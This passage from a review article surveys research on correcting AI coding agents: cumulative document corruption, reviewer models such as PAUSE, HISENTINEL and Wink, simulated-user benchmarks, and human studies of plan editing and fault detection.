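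But reasoning did not protect the models in Laban and colleagues' test, where the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of the others. The two results are compatible because a reasoning model can do a fresh addition without relying on its earlier sums. If it has guessed wrongly what the user wants, as with an agent that has decided on infinite scroll, careful reasoning from that guess produces more of the wrong thing.

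### Damage that builds up in the files

Starting a new conversation does not remove a mistake that is already in the files. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such mistakes by asking models to make a change and then reverse it. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Each edit took place in a new session, so only the documents could carry over.

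After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average over all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the exception among the 52 kinds of document, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. The risk is therefore much lower for an engineer whose agent edits only Python than for one whose agent also maintains documentation, diagrams or configuration in unusual formats.

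The damage accumulated but did not speed up. Opus 4.6 scored 94% after the first round trip and would have ended at 55% if each later one had done the same proportional damage, but it ended at 73%. The first score was still a poor predictor of the final one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after the first round trip, then finished at 48% and 64% respectively. Nobody inspected the work between edits, so the study shows the effect of unreviewed editing but not how much of the damage a reviewer would have caught.

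Code can keep all its functions through repeated revision and still become less safe. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, had a language model "improve" code over repeated rounds, using four styles of prompt and producing 400 samples. After five rounds they counted 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities. They concluded that people should review the code between rounds, which is sensible advice, but the experiment had no group in which people did so. The later editing tests by Laban and colleagues don't measure security, so they can't tell us whether newer models still have this problem. (How often vulnerabilities appear in real sessions is a separate question, which the session logs address.)

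### Smaller steps with nobody checking them

Test-driven development (TDD) is a traditional way of writing software in small, checked steps. A programmer writes one failing test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and repeats. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, reports a small experiment on whether TDD helps an agent working alone. Sonnet 4.6 wrote small pieces of business software, sometimes with instructions to follow TDD and sometimes without, and Opus 4.8 ranked the results without knowing which method had produced them.

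TDD did slightly worse overall. In three of the five batches, both ordinary solutions ranked above both TDD solutions. In another, one TDD solution ranked first and the other TDD solution ranked last. In the batch with the largest task, the TDD solutions ranked between the two ordinary ones. The TDD runs also used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, though many of those were cheap re-reads of earlier text. The sample is even smaller than it looks because three batches reused the same two ordinary solutions, and a model's ranking is a debatable measure of quality. A more objective measure, the number of small faults planted in the code that the tests caught, favoured neither method.

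Opus looked through the session records for a reason and found that in the ordinary runs the agent had designed the whole program before writing any of it, while in the TDD runs it had arrived at a design one test at a time and rarely gone back to change it. One TDD solution added a count of employees to a dollar total and included a test that required the wrong figure. A person reading that test would have had a good chance of spotting the problem. The article describes a version of TDD in which someone reads each failing test before the agent continues, but its experiment covered only the version in which the agent works alone.

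### Who supplies the correction

Early work on self-repair, in which a model tries to fix its own failed program, suggested that the hard part was finding the cause of the failure. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that self-repair often did little better than using the same amount of computing to make fresh attempts. When human programmers instead of GPT-4 explained the fault, the share of repairs that passed all the tests rose from about a third to about a half.

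Those models are long obsolete, but a recent experiment with coding agents points to the same conclusion. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) took 223 failed attempts by Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small open model, at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects. They restored each attempt to a point shortly before the agent first tried to edit the project's source code, gave the agent one of several kinds of help, and let it continue.

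| What the agent received | Failed tasks it then solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 223 (4.0%) |
| A message asking it to reconsider its reasoning | 13 of 223 (5.8%) |
| A repair plan from its own model | 12 of 223 (5.4%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 of 223 (9.9%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 of 223 (13.9%) |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 of 223 (35.4%) |

Telling the agent that its reasoning might be wrong was hardly better than letting it carry on. It needed to be told what to do instead, because its own model could not work that out. Mehta's agents, by contrast, fixed every broken container from a description of the symptom alone. They were stronger models, but the description also gave them a new fact about how the program behaved, which the agents here did not get from being told to reconsider their reasoning.

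A much stronger model wrote the best plans, so part of the gain comes from that model's ability to solve the task. It may also have seen some of the published fixes during training. The comparison is still fair for a developer who knows the codebase better than the agent does, but the weaker plans in the table are probably a better guide for one who knows less. Bad advice can also do harm. When Patel and colleagues applied plans from another small model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, to 178 tasks the agent had originally solved, the agent failed 26 of them. It failed 10 when it resumed from the same point without a plan.

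The failed attempt did little harm in this setting. With GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, agents that resumed their old work solved 79 tasks, while agents that started from scratch solved 81 but made about twice as many calls to the model. So there is less reason to start a fresh conversation when the earlier turns are mostly reading code and running tests, and the agent hasn't yet built anything on a wrong guess.

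### How automated reviewers work

An automated reviewer inspects an agent's work in progress and gives feedback in place of a person. It looks for actions that will make the task fail, whereas the classifiers that replace approval prompts look for dangerous actions.

In live use, PAUSE intervenes once, when the agent first tries to edit a source file. Until then, the agent reads the code, reproduces the bug and runs tests as usual. PAUSE blocks the edit and sends the task and the record of the work so far to a second model, the planner. The planner writes a plan covering the likely cause, the code to change and the reason for the change. PAUSE adds this plan to the conversation as a user message, and the agent continues with its files and history intact. Deciding when to intervene takes no judgement, because a program only has to check whether the agent is trying to edit a file on a fixed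 list.

In one agent framework, this raised Qwen3-Coder's success on SWE-bench Verified from 50.2% to 65.0%, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. A reviewer that inspected the work at regular intervals reached 67.6%, but the planning cost was nine times as high and the difference could be due to chance. There is only weak support for the idea that the best time for a correction is just before the first edit, when the agent has gathered evidence but not yet changed anything. The first edit came 60% of the way through a typical run. Among 161 failed tasks that Patel and colleagues restored at several points, a plan given shortly before the first edit rescued 56, compared with 43 for a plan given 20% of the way through and 50 for one given 90% of the way through. None of the differences was statistically significant. The source of the plan made a much bigger difference than its timing.

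*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HISENTINEL, which checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. When the agent proposes an edit or a command, a small language model reads the task, the history and the proposal. It then allows the action, redirects the agent, or pauses the work to ask a person for a missing fact, a preference or permission. To redirect the agent, it blocks the action and explains what seems wrong, so that the agent proposes another.

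The reviewer's task is difficult because it has to judge an action before seeing the result. Zhao and colleagues trained it on recorded sessions whose outcomes were already known. GPT-5.5 labelled points in these sessions according to whether stepping in would have made success more likely, and human auditors rejected a quarter of the interventions it suggested. A larger model learned to make these judgements knowing the outcome, and the small reviewer model learned to match them without seeing the outcome.

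With this reviewer, Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini (44%), up from 15 (30%). HISENTINEL intervened 242 times. By the paper's count, 109 interventions helped, 106 made no difference and 27 did harm. The interventions turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure. An older method, which used a reviewer of the same size and gave feedback every five steps, intervened 284 times, but only three interventions helped. It turned one failure into a success and six successes into failures, so the agent did worse with it than alone.

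Some of the improvement may be luck, because the test had only fifty tasks. When Zhao and colleagues reused stored calculations to save computing, the reviewer changed only a few of its decisions, but the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22. The gain was also smaller for a stronger agent, Sonnet 4.6, which went from 30 solved tasks to 33.

In the chain model, false alarms seemed likely to become the main problem as agents improve. For Qwen3-Coder, which fails most of these tasks, missed faults did more harm. Two variants of the reviewer raised fewer false alarms but missed more actions that needed stopping. The agent solved only 17 tasks with one variant and 18 with the other. An agent can sometimes recognise a mistaken objection and carry on, but nothing stops an error that the reviewer misses.

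Both of these tests used benchmark tasks, but the Wink system (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) ran in real sessions with engineers at Meta. Every few steps, a second model reads the session so far while the agent keeps working. It looks for departures from the instructions, endless loops and repeated failures to use a tool properly, problems that turned up in 29% of a large sample of sessions. If it finds one, Wink adds advice to the conversation that the agent can read but the engineer cannot.

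Agents recovered in 91% of the sessions in which Wink intervened once. A language model judged recovery from the next 15 steps, counting an agent as recovered if the particular misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress. The finished code could still be wrong, and some agents would have recovered without the advice. Comparisons between sessions with and without the advice show smaller effects. The detector found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when Wink was giving advice and in 18.6% when it was only monitoring. In a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink switched on, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens.

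Even with an automated reviewer, engineers at Meta still made nearly all the interventions they would have made without it. The trial didn't measure whether the code was correct, so it is unclear whether the 4.2% of interventions they didn't make had become unnecessary or were overlooked.

A person can do what these reviewers do only if they notice the fault in time, and they may not have long. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the decisive error came by step 7 and recovery was impossible by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure appeared only around step 16. Automated monitoring of the steps so far caught between 3.7% and 8.7% of the failures while the run could still be recovered.

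## Benchmarks with simulated users

Researchers give a simulated user the full requirements for a task and give the agent only some of them. If the request is just "add pagination", the simulated user can tell the agent that the developer wants numbered pages, which an automated reviewer couldn't do because it sees only the same request as the agent. Researchers can then hold the same conversation with many agents and measure how answers and corrections affect the result.

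### What a simulated user knows and when it speaks

Most of these benchmarks start from a task that has complete instructions and a set of tests. The agent receives a shortened version of the instructions and has to get the rest by talking to the simulated user. The same tests are then used to check whether the finished code is right.

Some simulated users speak only when the agent asks them something. In *Ambig-SWE* by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o plays the user and answers from the original bug report. If the report doesn't contain the answer, it replies that it doesn't have that information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) uses a stricter simulated user, which gives a prepared answer if a question matches one of the gaps the designers made in the task and otherwise replies only "irrelevant question".

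In other benchmarks, the simulated user reviews the agent's work. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user opens with a vague request, asks for a quick plan and approves it. Once the agent commits code, the simulated user searches and reads the files, compares them with the full instructions and raises one problem at a time. It can't reveal the tests because it never sees them, and its prompt tells it to leave internal details to the agent.

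*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds recorded sessions between real developers and agents. A simulator plays the developer, because the original messages may not fit what a new agent does. For example, "undo that" makes no sense if the new agent never did it. The simulator's prompt describes what the developer wanted and the conditions that led to each message. After every turn, the simulator reads a summary of the agent's work and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent.

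A message from any of these users can supply information the agent never had ("I meant numbered pages") or point out a mistake the agent could have avoided with what it already knew, such as a link to page 7 that opens page 8. A more complete request would have made only the first kind of message unnecessary, so it is hard to draw advice from a score that combines the two.

### Instructions that arrive during the work

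The 75 tasks in SWE-INTERACT come from three existing benchmarks of work in real codebases. Only the simulated user's manner comes from real sessions. It imitates the terse, exacting developers that Baumann and colleagues label Expert Nitpickers. With full instructions up front, GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 50.7%. With the simulated user, they solved 24.7% and 26.7%, averaged over two simulator models. The conversations also cost 3.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times as much for Opus 4.8.

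Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user, which explained the requirements when the agent asked for them. In the table, Opus 4.7 simulates both users.

| Agent | Full instructions up front | Neutral user | Nitpicking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
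| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two strongest agents, most of the loss already occurs with the neutral user. Revealing the requirements one at a time lowers their scores by another 4 to 7 percentage points, which on 75 tasks could be chance. So the slow release of instructions is probably not the main problem. One likely cause is that details get lost when a simulated user retells the instructions. The tests depend on exact names and interfaces. In one task they called a function with a single argument, which no agent could have guessed from the conversation because the simulated user had only described a version with two.

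GPT-5.5 sorted the causes of 287 failed runs, sometimes giving a run more than one label. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings accounted for 14%, and requirements the simulated user never mentioned for 12%. The rest were regressions, in which a later change broke something that had worked. In one run, the user had specified how a merge should behave when a setting was missing, the agent built it, and later revisions undid it. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a preliminary benchmark of 11 tasks, found more regressions when users changed their requirements. A developer who corrects an agent over many messages should therefore recheck the earlier points at the end. Restating them all in one message may also help, as it did in the chat tests by Laban and colleagues.

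These results don't show that correcting an agent does harm, because SWE-INTERACT has no comparison with agents that get the vague request and no follow-up. It does score how many of the task's goals each version of the code addressed, and for most agents this score rose as the comments came in. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 ended above 90%. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before receiving the rest.

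The benchmark also leaves out correction at the planning stage, when it takes the least work, because the simulated user approves even incomplete plans. In one task, matching imported authors to existing records in a library catalogue, GPT-5.5's plan covered 96 of 100 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19. A real developer could have objected to Gemini's plan before it wrote any code. The scores measure results when a user knows exactly what they want but waits for the first implementation before saying so.

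SWE-Together measures how much correction each agent needs, counting each explicit correction as 1 and each milder expression of doubt as 0.2. Wu and colleagues got 109 usable tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, because each task needed a starting state they could restore and an outcome they could check. The benchmark has no runs with full instructions up front, so it can't show how much getting them in pieces hurts performance.

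Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs and needed 1.38 corrections on average, while the weakest of the seven agents, MiniMax-2.7, passed 40% and needed 2.17. Across the seven, the correlation between success and correction was −0.92. We'd expect this if better agents make fewer mistakes for the user to object to, and we can't tell from it whether one more correction would have rescued a failed run. The pass mark is also strict. The changes saved from the original sessions reached it only 78% of the time, partly because the scoring includes steps that aren't visible in a finished change, such as explaining the cause of a bug before editing.

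### Which kinds of feedback help

Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, compared four kinds of feedback on short programming problems. They cut each problem down to a one-sentence summary and gave a simulated user the full problem. Unlike in the designs above, the simulated user also had a correct solution, which it was instructed not to leak. The exchange ended when the tested model's code was correct or after five rounds of feedback. The table shows the average share of test cases passed by ten models on three sets of problems.

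| | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Summary, model criticises itself | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Summary, user rewords it with more detail | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |
| Summary, user writes one sentence | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Summary, user writes a paragraph | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Summary, user suggests code changes | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

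Self-criticism did badly because the models couldn't supply the missing facts themselves. The results at the bottom are more surprising. On two of the three sets, models that started from a summary and received suggested code changes beat models that had the full problem from the start. Missing information can't explain that, because the full problem left nothing out. The simulated user could see a correct solution, so some of its suggestions were probably hints, and Pan and colleagues say that it may have supplied general problem-solving guidance as well as missing details. The models also had several attempts instead of one and were told when to stop. A developer who doesn't already have a correct solution can offer much less help.

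Rewording the problem comes closest to only supplying information, although the user had to keep the new version about as short as the summary. Rewording helped least on LiveCodeBench. Those problems were probably not in the training data of most of the models, whereas on the older problem sets a few extra details may have been enough for the models to identify the full problem.

The simulated user misjudged whether the code was correct in 4% to 23% of cases, depending on the feedback type and problem set. Models often improved their code anyway. When the feedback took the form of code changes, the stronger models were more likely to make their code worse after a correct verdict than after a wrong one. The benchmark's design may explain this. The exchange ended once the code was right, so a wrong verdict would nearly always have meant approving faulty code, and a model told that its code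 is correct has little reason to change it.

The ranking of the models changed with the feedback, by as many as four places on LiveCodeBench, though the best ones mostly stayed near the top. These models are long out of date, but rankings still seem to depend on how the user works. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 58 recorded sessions with five recent models and its own simulator. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks where the user's wishes didn't depend on what happened during the session, but fourth on the 23 where the user raised something new in response to an event such as a failing test. With one replay per task, the exact places don't mean much. Still, developers who prefer to specify everything in advance may be right to choose a different agent from those who prefer to steer.

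### When the agent may ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mainly by removing code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked with the full issue, the shortened issue alone, or the shortened issue and a simulated user they had to question. Every agent did significantly better with the simulated user than with the shortened issue alone, but significantly worse than with the full issue. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

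These figures are shares of the score with full information, not shares of the loss recovered. Suppose an agent solves 60 issues with full information, 40 without it and 54 after asking questions. It reaches 90% of its full score but recovers only 14 of the 20 issues it lost, or 70%, because it would have solved 40 without asking.

The simulated user could also tell the agent which files to change, information that people who report bugs often don't have. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it obtained this information and 38% of those where it didn't. But it obtained file locations in only 9% of issues, so they could have added at most about two points to its overall score. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives less than one point. Most of the recovery must have come from ordinary answers about what the software should do.

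The agents in that test had to ask questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full and shortened issues and made questions optional, Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened ones. A prompt stressing that questions were critical to success reduced this to 18%, with needless questions on only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any prompt, while Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every issue if the prompt encouraged questions at all. Sonnet 4 also asked better questions than most models, because it read the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there.

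Having a separate agent decide when to ask for clarification seems to help. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of underspecified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and it asked questions mainly on the harder issues. But *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among others, reports that agents using either this method or simple prompting still fail to ask many necessary questions. In the real sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

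Some gaps in a task become visible only during the work, so a developer who answers a long list of questions before the agent starts may still have to answer more later. Trinh and colleagues took 300 software and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value or two instructions that contradict each other. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the task description.

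Four leading agents solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks when given full information and three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved between 1% and 9%. The drop is less surprising because a task required all of its gaps to be filled, and the agents asked about only 24% to 36% of them. If an agent has a 35% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it finds all four 1.5% of the time, or about 4% of the time in at least one of three attempts. The designers also removed tasks that agents could pass by guessing. Missing information does less harm in ordinary requests, since a sensible guess is often right and a wrong one may not matter much.

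### Separating information from repair

In Ambig-SWE and HiL-Bench, the simulated user never looks at the agent's work, so apart from giving file locations, it can help only by supplying information missing from the instructions. The runs with full instructions show roughly how much that information could help. These are the cleanest designs of the group, but they don't measure the effect of a person spotting a bug.

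To measure that, researchers would have to give every agent the complete instructions and have a simulated user point out mistakes to only some of the agents. None of these benchmarks does this. SWE-INTERACT aims to give the agent the same information by the end of both conditions, but its simulated user leaves out some requirements, and it comments on the work in only one condition. Pan and colleagues change the information, the number of attempts and the amount of help all at once. Gulati and colleagues hold the information constant but vary when it arrives. The PAUSE experiment in the previous section comes closest to testing repair. The agent had the full issue from the start, and a plan from a much stronger model rescued about a third of its failed attempts.

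### How closely simulated users resemble people

To test how realistic the simulator was, Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulator. The annotators mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

However, it is easier to simulate how developers write than how they react. Kim and colleagues replayed 89 recorded sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. They scored each replay by the goals it met and the number of messages it took. With a realistic simulated user, the version told to avoid those actions should score better. It won 55.6% of the comparisons with the SWE-Together simulator and 50.6% with the SWE-INTERACT simulator, neither distinguishable from chance. It won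 66.3% with Kim and colleagues' own simulator.

The simulators went wrong in different ways. In 96% of its replays, the SWE-Together simulator let the agent carry on at some point where the real user had stepped in, because none of its scripted messages fitted the new situation. In 70% of replays, the SWE-INTERACT simulator asked for extra work that the real user had never wanted. Kim and colleagues were comparing these two simulators with their own and had to adapt both to their tasks, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the rivals. Their own simulator was also imperfect. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them and another 38% as partly so.

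Scores also depend on which model plays the user. On SWE-INTERACT, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user (25.3% against 22.7%), but lower when GPT-5.5 played the user (24.0% against 30.7%). In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the user model shifted scores on customer-service tasks by up to 9 percentage points. The agent scored lower with their simulated users than with real people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones.

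The largest comparison with real people also comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to be more polite and volunteer more details. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to coding. A simulated user who nitpicks and withholds requirements on purpose could well make the agent's success rate too low instead of too high.

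Simulated users are probably more patient than real developers. In one long SWE-INTERACT run, the simulated user sent 27 messages and ran 332 commands to inspect the agent's files. With GPT-5.5 as the user and Opus 4.8 as the agent, the user averaged about 90 commands per task. Few developers would check that thoroughly, and fewer still would compare each version with a complete written list of what they wanted. In the chain model, such a user has a much higher detection rate than most people could manage, so the benefit of its corrections is probably closer to an upper limit than to an average.

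These users are less useful than people in another respect, because they don't think of new requirements when they see the agent's work. Kim and colleagues note that their simulated user never asks for anything the real user didn't ask for in the recording, even if the new agent's work would have given that person a new idea. The simulated user in SWE-INTERACT has its whole list of requirements before the agent writes any code. Neither could, for example, look at a page of pictures and realise that the newest ones should come first.

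## Controlled experiments with people

In controlled experiments with people, participants have to notice the faults, and the researchers decide how involved each participant is or which tool they use.

### Editing the plan or checking the actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared human involvement at two stages of the same work. The analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-obsolete model. All bookings and payments were simulated.

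The agent first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm or searching for a flight. About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent carried out the plan, while the others had to accept it as it was. Within each half, He and colleagues let some participants approve each action, give feedback on it or replace it with one of their own, while the rest just received the result. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

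The table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

| Errand | Agent's plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
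| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Being able to edit a plan did not make people better at trusting correct plans and distrusting faulty ones, although He and colleagues had expected it to. People in all four groups judged about half of the plans correctly. The only significant difference was on the alarm errand, where those who could edit did worse.

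They also expected editing to improve the results. It did for the currency errand, but it made the results worse for the alarm errand and had no significant effect on the other four. Overall, the plans were slightly worse after people edited them.

The two hypotheses about checking actions also found little support. People judged the final result correctly about 65% of the time whether or not they had checked the actions. Checking improved the results significantly only for the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request and some participants noticed.

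The results supported none of the four hypotheses. The paper's discussion is more positive and says that involvement can benefit performance, which is true of individual errands. On average, though, the group involved at both stages did only 2 percentage points better than the group involved in neither. Involvement also made the work more demanding, and people were less confident about whichever stage they had been involved in.

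### Why editing a plausible plan can fail

The currency errand shows that a plan can include everything the user wants and still be wrong. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in the same main step, but the agent took only one action per main step, so it left one out.

To prevent this, a participant had to split the step in two. The tutorial had explained the rule, but only about one in nine of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. None of the people who could only check the actions got one. They might have noticed that a transaction was missing, but by then they could no longer add a step.

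Most people saw nothing wrong with the faulty plans. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the errand and the group. One person who found the planning difficult said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Editing a plan that is already correct can't improve it and may make it worse. For the alarm errand, success was 92% among people who had to accept the plan and 78% among those who could change it. This is the false-alarm problem from the chain model.

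It is also hard to tell from a plan which faults matter. With nobody involved, the agent carried out the faulty credit card plan correctly 78% of the time. But about a third of the plans rated as perfect still led to a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action, which even a perfect review of the plan would have missed.

The exact percentages don't apply to engineering. The participants handled invented errands for bonuses of a few pence, and a current coding agent wouldn't skip half of a step because of how the step was numbered. Developers can also change the plan after seeing some code, which the participants couldn't do.

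But the reasons for failure seem to apply to engineering too. The ambiguous pagination plan would also look fine to most developers. The Japan trip example suggests that checking works better when people can compare a concrete choice with something they know they asked for. So a developer may find a question such as "numbered pages or infinite scroll?" more useful than a long plan to approve.

### When the agent drives

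The experiment by Chen and colleagues varied how much of the work the person did. With GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, participants had to run the code and set up the software themselves. With OpenHands, they could leave most of that to the agent and respond to the results. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent, and they had 40 minutes with each tool.

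Participants solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Some of the gain came from routine work such as installing the right versions of software, which took Copilot users time but which the agent usually did without being asked. Chen and colleagues had chosen tasks that existing agents had failed to solve, so the participants may have contributed something to the agent's higher score. But the agent never worked alone in this experiment, so the results don't measure that contribution.

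The agent also halved the amount of their own time that participants spent on tasks they solved, from an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot to 12.5 minutes. Including the time the agent spent working brings the total to 27.9 minutes, so a developer who just watches the agent saves effort but doesn't finish sooner. The comparison is rough because only five of the 20 participants succeeded with Copilot, and they weren't necessarily the same people who succeeded with the agent.

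Participants solved more tasks with the agent, but this may have reduced their understanding. Of the 20 participants, 11 said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the overall preference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). One said that Copilot's "bad code and errors" had helped them understand what was changing. Participants also tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

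A later experiment tested participants' understanding instead of asking them about it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools and had them build a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web. One tool was an agent that edited their files. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

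The students using the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular part was for. They did much worse on these questions than the chatbot group, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

Both groups then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did slightly better because they started with more complete websites. After adjusting for that head start, they did worse. In practice they would keep the head start, so using the agent did not leave them worse off on this task. But they might find it harder to correct an agent later, since that requires knowing what the code is supposed to do.

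Careful review was associated with better understanding. The seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on a test of web programming at the start (71% against 60%), so the review itself may not have caused the difference. Even the careful reviewers understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group.

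### Faults that pass the checks

Handing work to an agent makes review more important, but people often miss faults when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct for two tasks. For two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. For the last two, it broke a requirement or mishandled an unusual case but still passed the checks.

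Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and take as long as they needed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A developer's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether the code needs further checking.

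The rate varied widely by task, from 8% for the hardest fault to 75% for the easiest. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, but the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Longer checking might still help, but we can't tell how much, because participants chose how long to spend.

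A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that second figure comes from six people. Across all tasks, they did no better on silent faults after a visible failure than before one. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their earlier work, but practice could also explain the improvement.

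As a rough illustration, we can put the 39% rate into the chain model. For the 50-step task, the model then gives a 36% chance of success with no check, 49% with one final check and 53% with a check every ten steps. The two figures with checks are far below the 74% and 80% that the model gives for a person who catches four faults in five.

### Supervising several agents

Developers can start a second agent while the first is working, but then they have to keep track of both. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool intended to make this easier. The tool helps developers divide up the work, logs what each agent does, and has a dashboard showing which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer.

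The 16 participants, all from one company, worked on two small applications. Each application came with six requested changes, some of which depended on each other or affected the same file. Participants had 20 minutes for each application. They used ParallelPilot for one and GitHub Copilot, in as many sessions as they wanted, for the other. Long and colleagues varied the order and which application went with which tool.

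With ParallelPilot, participants completed an average of 5.69 of the six changes, compared with 4.19 without it. They also ran more agents at once, 3.25 at the busiest point compared with 2.31.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
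| Tracking every agent took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Switching sessions disrupted my focus | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, but the last two were not. By their own account, participants became much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but not noticeably better at changing what it did. Nobody independently measured whether the interventions worked. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

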